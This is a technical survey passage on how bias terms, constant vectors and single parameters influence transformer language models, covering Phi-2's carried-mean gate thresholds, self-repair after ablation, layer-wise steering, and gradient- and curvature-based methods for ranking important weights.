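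In language models, the closest experiment adds a constant to one activation. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) describes adding a number Δ to one coordinate of the vector that enters the down-projection W_down, at every token of the prompt and the answer, to control a model's investment bias. This is equivalent to adding a scalar bias at that point. The constant is added after the gate, so it can't switch that gate on or off. It adds the same vector, Δ times one column of W_down, to the residual stream that later layers receive at each token.

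*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) also intervenes on single units. In Qwen3-4B, intervening on one unit at a calibrated strength switched the model's text from English to Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. The unit ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient, so its gradient was a poor predictor of its effect on the output. Twelve prompts are too few to show how reliable the switch is.

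Most other evidence from language models concerns many units at once. For example, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) pushed a model towards a language by adding a constant to every unit identified as specific to that language. Each constant was the unit's average activation on text in that language.

### From one bias to a whole layer

Adding a constant vector v to a layer's input is equivalent to changing the bias of every unit in that layer. If unit i has weights w_i and bias b_i, then

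w_i·(x + v) + b_i = w_i·x + (b_i + w_i·v)

The vector therefore moves gate i by w_i·v on every input. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) used this identity in reverse to make an image classifier treat images shifted by a constant u exactly as the original classifier treated unshifted ones. Instead of retraining, it subtracted w·u from each bias in the first hidden layer.

The identity is only approximate for a vector v added to a transformer's residual stream, because normalisation rescales v by different amounts at different token positions.

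The combined effect of thousands of small shifts depends on their signs. Suppose a feed-forward block has 10,000 gates, and the shift in each one raises or lowers a given token's score by 0.001.

- If all the effects have the same sign, they add up to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. This multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000.
- If the signs are random and independent, most of the effects cancel. The variances add, so the typical total is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, which changes the odds by about 10%.

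The total of aligned effects grows in proportion to the number of gates, while the total of random effects grows with the square root of that number. With 10,000 gates, the aligned total is 100 times the typical random total. If the effects are only partly aligned, with 55% positive and 45% negative, the total is still ten times the typical random one. The same arithmetic applies when error signals add up over token positions.

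The sign of each effect depends on whether v raises or lowers the gate's pre-activation and whether a rise in that gate raises or lowers the token's score. A vector can open every gate in a layer and still have little effect on a particular token if the gates' outputs cancel. A random control vector with the same norm usually produces effects of mixed sign, so it often does very little. Real gates aren't independent, and their effects don't add exactly, so these totals are only a rough guide.

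### A network can build its own constant

Because a bias is equivalent to a weight on a constant input, a network can build its own biases from inputs that hardly vary. Let μ be the average of a layer's input x over many texts. The pre-activation then splits into two parts:

w·x + b = (w·μ + b) + w·(x − μ)

The part in brackets is the same on every input, so it acts as the unit's effective bias even in a model with no bias parameters.

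*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes a small weight edit that stopped a Qwen3.5 model from getting stuck in loops of reasoning. Qwen3.5's linear layers have no biases, but the edit was concentrated on the most nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers, so it amounted to adding a constant vector to the residual stream. To check this, the experimenters added a constant vector in each of those layers of the unedited model. On 96 maths problems, this version scored 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the original. The original finished only one answer, while the edited model finished 69 and the version with added vectors finished 57, so the vectors did not reproduce the edit perfectly.

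### The gates of Phi-2

In the single-author preprint *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) measured where the effective bias comes from in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2's gates use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and each gate has its own scalar bias. In a sample of 400 gates, the median gate had a positive activation at 7.6% of token positions, compared with 48% in a copy of the model with random weights.

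The gates' own biases, b, contribute almost nothing to this. A gate's average pre-activation over the texts is exactly w·μ + b, where μ is the average normalised vector entering the block. At layer 10, the median of w·μ was −1.226 and the median of b was −0.022. Across the four middle layers in Tuomi's main table, w·μ was typically 48 to 56 times as large as b in magnitude, and it was larger in more than 99.9% of gates.

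Each gate needs only a weak alignment with μ for this to happen. The median absolute cosine between a gate's weights and μ was 0.07 to 0.12, depending on the layer, compared with a typical value of about 0.013 for two random vectors of Phi-2's width, 2,560. The alignments are mostly negative in the trained model, so the carried mean pushes most of the gates down together, whereas in the random copy they have no common sign.

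To test whether the gates depend on this constant, Tuomi removed the residual stream's component along its average direction at layer 10 in 39 documents, but did not edit the first 16 token positions. The share of activations above 0.5 rose about ninefold, from roughly 1% to nearly 10%. Halving the component raised the share by 2.3 percentage points, and doubling it lowered the share by 0.9 points. We'd expect this asymmetry if the gates are usually off.

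The removal also changed the model's next-token predictions. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, was 0.52 after the removal, compared with 0.022 for a norm-matched control. In a separate test on 16 sentences, with the removal at layer 16, the prediction error rose by 0.94 where the model had been uncertain about the next token and by 0.04 where it had been confident. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a constant mainly changes close predictions.

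The effect also spread to later tokens. When Tuomi removed the component at eight consecutive positions in layer 6, the predictions 32 tokens later changed 54 times as much as they did under the norm-matched control.

### Is the average direction special?

Removing any part of the residual stream might disturb the gates, so interpreting the result depends on the controls. At layer 10, removing the average direction raised the share of activations above 0.5 by 8.6 points, while subtracting a component of the same size in a random direction raised it by only 0.15 points. In the random-weight copy, removing the average direction had almost no effect on the gates. This shows that the dependence comes from training, but it is weak evidence about which direction matters, because the gates in that copy have no shared inhibition to remove.

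Normalisation might also have caused the result. Removing a component shortens the stream vector, and normalisation then enlarges the rest, which could push gates over their thresholds. Tuomi therefore kept the component's size and sign at each position but pointed it in another direction.

| Replacement for the average direction at layer 10 | Cosine with the original | Change in share of activations above 0.5 (points) | KL divergence |
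|---|---|---|---|
| None (component removed) | – | +8.45 | 0.516 |
| Original direction with its coordinates shuffled | −0.003 | +8.40 | 0.950 |
| Random direction | 0.011 | +7.78 | 0.484 |
| Sum of output vectors for function words | 0.096 | +7.40 | 0.395 |
| Average direction of layer 18 | 0.940 | +0.27 | 0.004 |

Replacing the direction with a random one preserved the stream's length but opened the gates almost as much as removing it did. Only a direction close to the original kept them shut. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the direction matters, though it comes from one layer of one model and 23 documents.

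All these edits could put the model in states that no real text would produce. Prompts that repeat one token partly address this objection, because they weaken the carried mean without any edit. On such prompts, the divisor in the normalisation step grew by a factor of 8 to 15. At layer 24, the component along the average direction fell from 7.1 to 1.0, and the share of positive activations rose from 8.7% to 79.1%. However, the prompt has to be extreme, since the divisor returned to normal when the repeated sequence was four tokens long instead of one.

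In the study, a gate's average pre-activation had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the share of positions at which the gate was on. Tuomi warns that this is close to a tautology, because the first number is the mean of a distribution and the second is the fraction of that same distribution above zero. Shuffling the averages among the gates still gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. When the random-weight copy was given averages drawn from the trained model, the correlation was 0.984, higher than in the trained model itself.

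Replacing μ with a random vector of the same length in the calculation reduced the correlation to between 0.06 and 0.09. Tuomi takes this drop as evidence that the direction is special, but the evidence seems weak. The product of a gate's weights with a random vector is not the gate's average pre-activation, so there was little reason to expect it to predict anything. The removal and replacement experiments don't have this problem.

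### Other models and the exception of OPT

The same pattern appears in several other models. The carried mean supplies 15 to 18 times as much of the effective bias as the gate biases do in GPT-2-medium, and 38 to 43 times as much in Pythia-1.4B. Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B have no gate biases, so the carried mean supplies all of it. Tuomi repeated the removal experiment in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The removal raised the share of positive activations by about 32 and 30 points respectively, while the norm-matched control changed it by about 0.01 points.

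The two models from OPT, an older Meta family, are the exception. They carry a similar constant in the residual stream, but the bias in their normalisation step pushes the gates in the opposite direction with almost equal strength. Each contribution has a magnitude of about 0.5 to 0.6, but they sum to only about 0.006. The OPT models were also the only ones in the sample to use ReLU, so the activation function could explain the difference, or it could be something else about the family.

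The ratio of 48 to 56 understates the role of biases in Phi-2 because it counts only the gates' own biases. Biases in the normalisation step and in earlier blocks also feed into the carried mean, and Tuomi estimates that they account for 41% to 47% of it. The three models tested without any such biases compute the whole constant from their inputs, so the source of the constant depends on the architecture. In Phi-2, the constant's direction is also mostly distinct from that of the massive activations.

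Public checkpoints of Pythia-410M show how the constant develops during training. The gate biases started at zero and stayed below about 0.04 in typical size, while w·μ reached 0.84 to 0.95 by step 4,000. The biases were never ahead of w·μ at any stage. This is a single training run, but the gradient formulas suggest a reason for the result.

Suppose μ is nearly constant and the error signals add up to G. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes the bias by −ηG and the weights by about −ηGμ, which changes the carried mean, w·μ, by about −ηG|μ|². The carried mean therefore changes about |μ|² times as much as the bias. In Phi-2 the length of μ is between 6.6 and 10.1, so the predicted ratio is between about 44 and 102. The measured ratio, between 48 and 56, falls in that range. The match may be a coincidence, because developers usually train language models with optimisers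 that rescale the step for each parameter. If it isn't, the difference in step size would explain why a network can leave its gate biases almost unused.

### Networks that train only their biases

In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) studied how much a network can learn by changing only its biases, which act on every input, while its random weights stay fixed. They proved that a network with one hidden layer can still approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, to any chosen accuracy and with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if the layer is wide enough. The result holds for ReLU units and depends on adjusting the whole vector of hidden biases, not a single bias.

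The proof uses biases to turn units off. It starts with a small, fully trained network that approximates the target function. A very wide layer of random units almost certainly contains a group whose weights and biases are close to those of the small network. The proof then gives every other unit a bias negative enough to keep its pre-activation from rising above zero, so those units output zero on every input. The remaining group computes nearly the same function as the small network.

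The difficulty is the width. If the small network has n hidden units, and q is the chance that a given group of n random units matches it closely enough, the proof guarantees success with probability 1 − δ for any width

m ≥ n ln δ / ln(1 − q)

Every parameter in the group has to match at once, so q shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters. In an example from Williams and colleagues, the target has one input, three hidden units and one output. For an error of at most 0.05 in each parameter and a 10% risk of failure, the bound requires 8.34 trillion hidden units, which implies that q is about one in 1.2 trillion. Williams and colleagues regard the theorem as proof that such a network exists, not as an estimate of how wide it must be.

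In practice, much narrower networks were enough. Williams and colleagues trained a network with 32,000 hidden units on seven image-classification tasks, keeping the same random weights throughout and learning a separate bias vector for each task. It performed about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks, and was significantly worse on only one, which used handwritten Japanese characters. It had 32,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 25 million in the fully trained network. Having fewer trainable parameters helps only during training, since the network still has to store and use all the random weights.

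Training partly followed the mechanism in the proof. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, Williams and colleagues compared training the biases with training a mask that could only switch units on or off. Training the biases gave 93.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 91.9% for the mask. Keeping only the roughly 6,200 units whose activations varied substantially between images lowered accuracy by about one point. Many units therefore contributed little, but the trained biases did more than switch units on or off.

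The random weights still limit what the biases can do. Williams and colleagues proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, over a finite number of time steps. They then trained the biases of a 675-unit recurrent network to generate a repeating wave. This worked only if the random recurrent weights were large enough. With weights about 10% smaller, the network produced the first peak and then a flat line. Fully trained networks with the same number of trainable parameters did not depend on the initial weight size in this way.

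## Why does the same change matter more at one depth than at another?

A constant vector added at an early layer passes through more of the network than one added late. Later layers can enlarge, shrink or cancel it, so its effect on the output depends on the layer where it is added.

### How a change travels to the output

Let x_ℓ be the residual stream after layer ℓ, and let F_ℓ be everything that layer ℓ adds to the stream, including the effect of normalising its input:

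x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(x_(ℓ−1))

Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector v after layer ℓ. The output of the next layer then changes by about J_(ℓ+1) v, where J_(ℓ+1) is the matrix of derivatives of F_(ℓ+1), known as its Jacobian. The stream still contains v as well, so the total change after layer ℓ+1 is

v + J_(ℓ+1) v = (I + J_(ℓ+1)) v

where I is the identity matrix. The same step applies at every later layer. If L is the last layer and g is the gradient of the output measure m with respect to the final stream, then

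change in m ≈ g · (I + J_L)(I + J_(L−1)) ⋯ (I + J_(ℓ+1)) v

If the change adds a constant at every token, each vector in this formula covers all token positions, and the Jacobians include the effects that positions have on each other through attention.

If all the Jacobians were zero, a small v would have the same effect at every depth. The differences between layers therefore come from the Jacobians, not from the skip connections. Similarly, Huan and Yuan (2026) argue in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that skip connections can preserve an imbalance in sensitivity between token positions if one exists at the output, but don't create one by themselves.

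With two layers left, the product expands to

g·v + g·J₁v + g·J₂v + g·J₂J₁v

These terms are the direct effect of v, its effect through each layer alone, and its effect through both in turn. Each additional layer doubles the number of terms, and the terms can be positive or negative. A change that grew by 5% at each of 20 later layers would reach the output at 2.65 times its original size, while one that shrank by 5% at each layer would reach it at 36%.

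After the last layer, only g·v remains. A constant added there can't open a gate or redirect attention, and adding it at earlier token positions doesn't change the current prediction.

### The growing stream

Because RMS normalisation divides the stream by r, the root mean square of its entries, a small v changes the normalised stream by about

(v − the part of v along x) / r

The Jacobian of each layer therefore contains a factor of 1/r, which falls as the stream grows. Phi-2's normalisation also subtracts the average entry, but gives the same factor.

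Tuomi found that the average length of Phi-2's stream rises from 25.9 at layer 2 to 131.9 at layer 28. A vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream would turn it by about 21 degrees at layer 2 but only about 4 degrees at layer 28. If the early vector stayed in the stream unchanged, by layer 28 it would be as small a share of the stream as a vector of the same length added there. The early vector matters more because it has already affected the layers in between, where the stream was shorter.

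The carried mean, which keeps most of Phi-2's gates shut, gives a direct comparison of depths, because Tuomi edited it at layers 6 and 14 as well as at layer 10. The table gives the median KL divergence from the original predictions:

| Change to the carried mean | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.427 | 0.519 | 0.274 |
| Halved | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Increased by half | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
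| Doubled | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| Norm-matched control for removal | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Removing the mean did about five times as much damage at layer 6 as at layer 14. The size of the edit can't explain this, because the carried mean grows with depth, so the later edits removed a longer vector. The drop in damage between layers 6 and 10 is clear, but the 95% intervals for layers 10 and 14 overlap slightly.

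The number of remaining layers can't explain the result by itself either. The control did slightly less damage at layer 6 than at layer 14, and in a copy of Phi-2 with random weights, the damage from removing the mean was between 0.32 and 0.38 at all three layers. The effect depends on how the trained layers process this direction. Removal raised the share of gate activations above 0.5 by 10.3 points at layer 6 and by 7.5 points at layer 14. Those increases differ by about a quarter, whereas the KL divergence differed by about four fifths, so most of the difference in damage seems to arise further downstream.

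Doubling the mean reverses the ranking of the layers and does the most damage at layer 14. A ranking of layers can therefore depend on whether an edit strengthens or weakens the same component.

The table also shows where the Jacobian formula is inaccurate. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's size, so removing the whole mean should produce about four times the divergence of removing half of it. The actual ratio was about 30 at layer 6, 13 at layer 10 and 8 at layer 14. Doubling the mean produced between 3.3 and 5.5 times the divergence of increasing it by half. In Phi-2, the formula therefore predicts the effect of strengthening the mean reasonably well but the effect of removing it poorly, especially in early layers.

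### Predicting the gain of each layer

For small edits, a much smaller model can sometimes predict which layers matter. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, built such a model for three sizes of GPT-2, using ten classification tasks, including sentiment and toxicity. At each depth, they took the difference between the two classes' average streams at the last token and scaled it to length 1 to get a concept direction.

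They then approximated each layer's Jacobian around the model's state on a given prompt. GPT-2-large's residual stream has 1,280 coordinates, but they kept only 32 directions. One was the concept direction, and they chose the other 31 by tracking how later layers transform a vector added along the concept direction. Multiplying the resulting 32 × 32 matrices predicts each layer's gain, which is the change in the final concept score per unit of vector added at that layer.

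To test the predictions, they added and subtracted 0.1 times the concept direction at each layer of the full model, using new prompts.

| Model | Mean rank correlation between predicted and measured gains | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The agreement for GPT-2-large is strong, but correlations test only the shape of the gain curve, not its absolute height. The edits were also small, so the results concern sensitivity more than the large changes common in steering. The concept score measures the final stream along the concept direction, not the text the model writes. The evidence for improvement with model size comes from three models in one old family, and the improvement was clearer on average than on individual tasks.

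Nettasinghe and Joseph added the vector only at the last token and held the earlier tokens fixed. This loses nothing in their experiment, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. But a bias vector is added at every token, so their gains also leave out the part of its effect that reaches the last token through attention to earlier ones.

They also used the predicted gains to divide an intervention among layers. If layer k has gain g_k and receives u_k units of its concept direction, then

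total effect ≈ Σ g_k u_k

energy = Σ u_k²

Making each u_k proportional to g_k achieves a given effect with the least energy. In GPT-2-large, adding the same amount at every layer typically needed two to five times as much energy as this schedule. Using only the last layer often needed about ten times as much, and using one early or random layer often needed even more. Nettasinghe and Joseph also tested a single middle layer. They give no separate ratio for it, but describe single-layer schedules in general as much less efficient.

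This definition of energy favours spreading the change across layers. If all 36 layers of GPT-2-large had the same gain, using one layer would take 36 times as much energy as using them all equally. By the same calculation, a tenfold penalty for using only the last layer implies that its gain is nearly twice the root mean square gain across layers. The last layer can therefore be one of the more effective places to add a vector, even though using it alone is inefficient.

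In the GPT-2 experiment, edits at early layers usually worked poorly, whereas removing the carried mean from Phi-2 did the most damage at early layers. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different vectors, edit sizes, token positions and output measures. The concept direction also changes with depth, so the GPT-2 experiment tested a different vector at each layer.

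### How later layers compensate

Removing a component sometimes does less harm than its own contribution would suggest, because the outputs of later components change to partly compensate. This is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces the discovery to work by Kevin Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, which described "backup" behaviour in attention heads.

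In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on prompts about facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the amount a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top token. The total effect is the change in that score when experimenters replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the later layers.

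For most prompts and layers, the total effect of replacing an output was smaller than the direct effect. We'd expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement also removes information from the input to later layers. The two measures agreed well only in late layers. In one example, ablating the attention block of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the top token's score lowered it less after the ablation.

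The Jacobian formula shows how later layers can hide an early component's influence. Suppose a component's direct effect, g·v, is 3 and the terms involving later layers add up to −2. Ablating the component then changes the output by only 1. Early components have more layers after them, so more of these negative terms can arise. An experimenter who ranks layers by ablation could therefore conclude that an early layer contributes little even when its direct effect is large.

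Ablation still correctly measures a different quantity, which is how much removing the component changes the output. That change is 1, whatever the reason. Self-repair hides the component's contribution to the output, but it does reduce the component's leverage.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

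If a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. This happened for many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and it sometimes overshot, so that removing a head improved the prediction.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation. Let S and S′ be the size of the stream before and after the ablation. If nothing else responds, then

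change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′, the ratio of the old normalisation scale to the new one, is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

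### Compensation before anything is missing

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation called "self-repair" is an opposing effect that exists before the ablation, although the term suggests that later components react to damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer.

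They varied the signal in those neurons' activations with a dose λ. At λ = 1 the activation was normal, at 0 it was halfway between its values for a true statement and the matching false one, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer. The contribution followed an approximately straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ

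A component with a negative γ counteracts the signal in the intact model, and counteracts it less when the signal is weakened. A component that switched on only after damage would produce a flat line followed by a bend. Of 81 downstream components, such as single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

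This is good evidence that the opposition is present all along, but it comes from only one task and one answer token. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold elsewhere. They attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because swapping in an activation from the opposite statement may not shorten the residual stream as deleting a head's output does.

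If the straight-line account is right, the Jacobian formula already includes this kind of self-repair. The opposing components are negative terms in the product, and experimenters notice them only when an ablation changes their size.

Phi-2's stream also gradually rebuilds its carried mean after removal, because each layer adds a small vector roughly aligned with the mean whether or not it has been removed. After removal at layer 6, the alignment returned to normal by layers 26 to 30. When Tuomi removed the mean at all the measured layers from 6 onwards, the KL divergence was 4.38, about three times the figure for layer 6 alone. Ablating the mean at one layer therefore understates how much Phi-2 depends on it across all its layers. When the repeated removal started at layer 14 instead, the KL divergence was only 0.55.

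Later layers can't always make up for early damage, as the collapse of Llama-7B without its super weight shows. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that in models that make predictions from tables of data, skipping, repeating or swapping layers sometimes harmed the prediction at that point in the network without harming the final one much. In TabPFN 2.5, however, performance typically didn't recover after changes to early layers.

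### When "layer" means something else

Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed in Task-Induced Implicit Neural Representation Weight Spaces?*, trained a small network to reproduce each image, so that its weights and biases encoded the image. A transformer then classified the image from those weights and biases. The experimenters changed the biases in the transformer's input but left its own parameters alone, so their result is not direct evidence that early biases matter more, although it may look like it.

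Neutralising all the bias entries lowered accuracy by 17.0 percentage points on average across five classifiers, while neutralising a comparable weight entry lowered it by less than half a point. Neutralising only the biases from layer 0 of the image network lowered accuracy by 5.91 points on average across six classifiers, compared with 0.41 points for layer 3.

Both sets of biases enter the classifier at its first layer, so they pass through the same number of its layers. The result shows that the classifier relies more on information from the image network's early biases, but it doesn't show how changing one of those biases would affect the image network itself.

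### Does the best layer transfer?

A layer that works well for steering one model may not work in another. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this by pushing the stream at one layer along a direction that separates two languages. The experiments used Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16. These were the layers where steering worked best:

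| Model and language change | Effective layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English to Chinese | 17–23 | 71–96% |
| Qwen, English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 | 21–29% and 71–88% |
| Qwen, Spanish to English | 12–17 | 50–71% |
| Llama, English to Chinese | 4–6 and 11–16 | 25–38% and 69–100% |
| Llama, English to Spanish | 4–10 and 14–16 | 25–63% and 88–100% |

Effective relative depths partly carry over between the two models. A depth of about 88% (layer 21 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) is within an effective range for all four changes away from English, but it is too late for Qwen's change from Spanish to English. Llama also has an early effective range for Chinese that Qwen lacks. Two small models can't establish a general rule. In the GPT-2 study, the best depth also varied between tasks, with gains rising almost to the last layer on some and levelling off across the middle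 and late layers on others.

The vector's direction mattered as well as its size. At layer 18 of Qwen, steering from English to Chinese produced text that was 99.4% Chinese by character, compared with 2.7% for a control vector of the same norm. The effect was less specific in Llama's late layers, where random vectors also changed the language somewhat. Srivastav scaled each vector by the gap between the two languages at that layer, so the same strength setting could produce vectors of different lengths at different depths.

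The best layer also depends on the measure. At Qwen's last layer, every strength tested produced almost entirely Chinese text, but Srivastav reports that the output tended to collapse into repetition. This may be because a constant added so late favours the same tokens at every step. The lowest strength listed, 0.5, was an exception, with 98.1% Chinese characters and a repetition rate of only 3.6%, which is slightly lower than the rate for a recommended setting at layer 17.

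Removing the language direction ranked the layers differently from adding to it. When Qwen was answering in Chinese, removal at early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at its normal 89.0%, but removal at the last layer cut it to 17.6%. In Llama, removal at the last layer cut the share from 93.4% to 26%. This may be because later layers can rebuild the language signal from the rest of the stream, while no layers remain to restore it after the last one. Srivastav did not test this explanation. Removing Phi-2's carried mean did more damage at layer 6 than at layer 14 even though later layers rebuilt it, perhaps because many layers had to operate without it in the meantime.

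## How are high-leverage parameters located?

The most direct way to find a high-leverage parameter is to change each parameter in turn and measure the effect. This takes far too long in a large language model. If one test run of Llama-7B took a second, zeroing its roughly seven billion parameters one at a time would take about 220 years. Every super weight that Yu and colleagues list is in a down-projection matrix, but testing only the 1.4 billion or so weights in those matrices would still take about 46 years.

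*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) ruled out testing each parameter directly as too laborious, even though its network for reading handwritten digits had only about 2,600 parameters. It estimated the effects from derivatives instead. A backward pass gives the derivative for every parameter at once and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass that precedes it, so a complete first-order ranking takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

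### Estimating an ablation from the gradient

Let g be the derivative of the output measure m with respect to a parameter θ. Zeroing the parameter changes it by −θ, so the estimated ablation effect is

m(0) − m(θ) ≈ −gθ

For a weight W_jk in a down-projection, g has two parts. One is the gated activation a_k that the weight multiplies. The other is e_j, the derivative of m with respect to the output coordinate j that the weight feeds. At a single token position, the estimate is therefore

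−gθ = −e_j × a_k × W_jk

With several positions, we add up the products e_j a_k before multiplying by the weight.

Methods for finding important weights disagree partly because many of them use only some of the formula's factors. Ranking by magnitude uses only W_jk. Ranking by gradient uses e_j and a_k but ignores the size of the weight. The search for super weights looks for a large product of a_k and W_jk but ignores how the rest of the network responds to it.

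### Why the average loss has almost no gradient

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, or prediction error, over the training data. At a minimum of this loss, its derivative with respect to every parameter is zero, since otherwise a small step would reduce the loss further. The estimate −gθ is then zero for every parameter, even one whose removal would destroy the model's performance. Real training stops near a minimum, so the estimates aren't all zero, but their ranking may mostly reflect noise and unfinished training.

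The derivative of the loss on an individual input can be nonzero even when the derivative of the average loss is zero. Suppose the loss is (θ − 1)² on one input and (θ − 3)² on another. The average is lowest at θ = 2, where the two derivatives are 2 and −2 and cancel. The derivative of a chosen behaviour, such as the probability of a refusal or the score of the word "yes", can also be far from zero in a fully trained model, because training did not minimise that measure.

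Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large parameters, can make the first-order ranking misleading in another way. Suppose the penalty is λθ² for each parameter. At the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the derivative of the loss alone is −2λθ, so

−gθ = 2λθ²

This ranks the parameters purely by magnitude.

### Adding curvature

The next term in the approximation uses the second derivative, h, which measures how sharply the slope changes as θ changes:

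m(0) − m(θ) ≈ −gθ + ½hθ²

Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training had reached a minimum, so they dropped the gradient term and scored each parameter by ½hθ², which they called its saliency. They wanted to shrink the network by deleting the parameters with the lowest scores. A researcher looking for outsized influence can use the same scores to find the parameters with the highest saliency.

Computing h for every parameter takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is much larger because it has an entry for every pair of parameters. It would have about 6.5 million entries for Le Cun and colleagues' network and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with seven billion parameters. They ignored the entries for pairs of different parameters, which don't affect the estimate for a single deletion. This assumes that the effect of deleting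 several parameters is the sum of the effects of deleting each one.

Deleting the least salient parameters first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest first, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same graph. The predicted error matched the actual error for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters, and was too low after that. Le Cun and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the deleted parameters and to higher-order terms, which matter more when the deleted parameters are large. These terms are a particular problem in a search for outsized parameters, because the approximation is least reliable for large changes.

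Curvature does have one clear advantage over the average gradient. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used squared error as the loss and showed that, when a network fits its training data well,

h ≈ average over examples of (∂output/∂θ)²

A parameter that affects many outputs in different directions can have an average gradient of zero and a large h, because positive and negative derivatives cancel when averaged but their squares don't.

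### When other weights can compensate

Hassibi and Stork's own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian, H. The score for weight q, whose value is θ, is

θ² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of H. The score estimates how much the loss rises after someone deletes the weight *and* adjusts all the others to compensate as well as possible. It can therefore be much lower than the effect of plain ablation.

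Suppose two weights both equal 1, the loss has a second derivative of 2 with respect to each, and the Hessian entry for the pair is 1.9. Zeroing one weight raises the loss by 1 if the other stays fixed, but by only about 0.1 if the other can then rise to 1.95. The deleted weight therefore has a large effect in the trained network, even though retraining could easily compensate for its removal.

Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. After either of the first two deletions, the network could not relearn the task. Deleting the weight selected by Optimal Brain Surgeon and adjusting the remaining weights as it specifies left the error at zero. When training started from different initial weights, the other methods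 sometimes selected a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

This experiment tested how well the methods find the *least* important weight in a tiny network, so it is weak evidence of how well they would find the most important one among billions. The full Hessian of a network that large is also too large to store.

### A case where the rankings disagree

Suppose a network has three weights, and each of three test examples uses only one of them. The loss on each example is half the squared error.

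- Weight A is 1, its input is 1 and the target is 3. The output is 1, so training has not finished fitting this example.
- Weight B is 2, its input is 1 and the target is 2. The output is exactly right.
- Weight C is −2 and feeds a ReLU unit with an input of 1 and a bias of 1. The pre-activation is −1, so the unit is off. The network multiplies the unit's activation by 10, and the target is 0, so the output is again exactly right.

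| Weight | First-order estimate, −gθ | Curvature term, ½hθ² | Actual rise in loss when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The gradient ranks A first and curvature ranks B first, but direct ablation shows that C matters most by far. Adding the two estimates gives the exact effect of ablating A or B, because the loss is a quadratic function of those weights. Small changes to C leave the unit off, so every derivative with respect to C is zero at its trained value and the sum misses its effect. Setting C to zero, however, turns the unit on and raises the output from 0 to 10.

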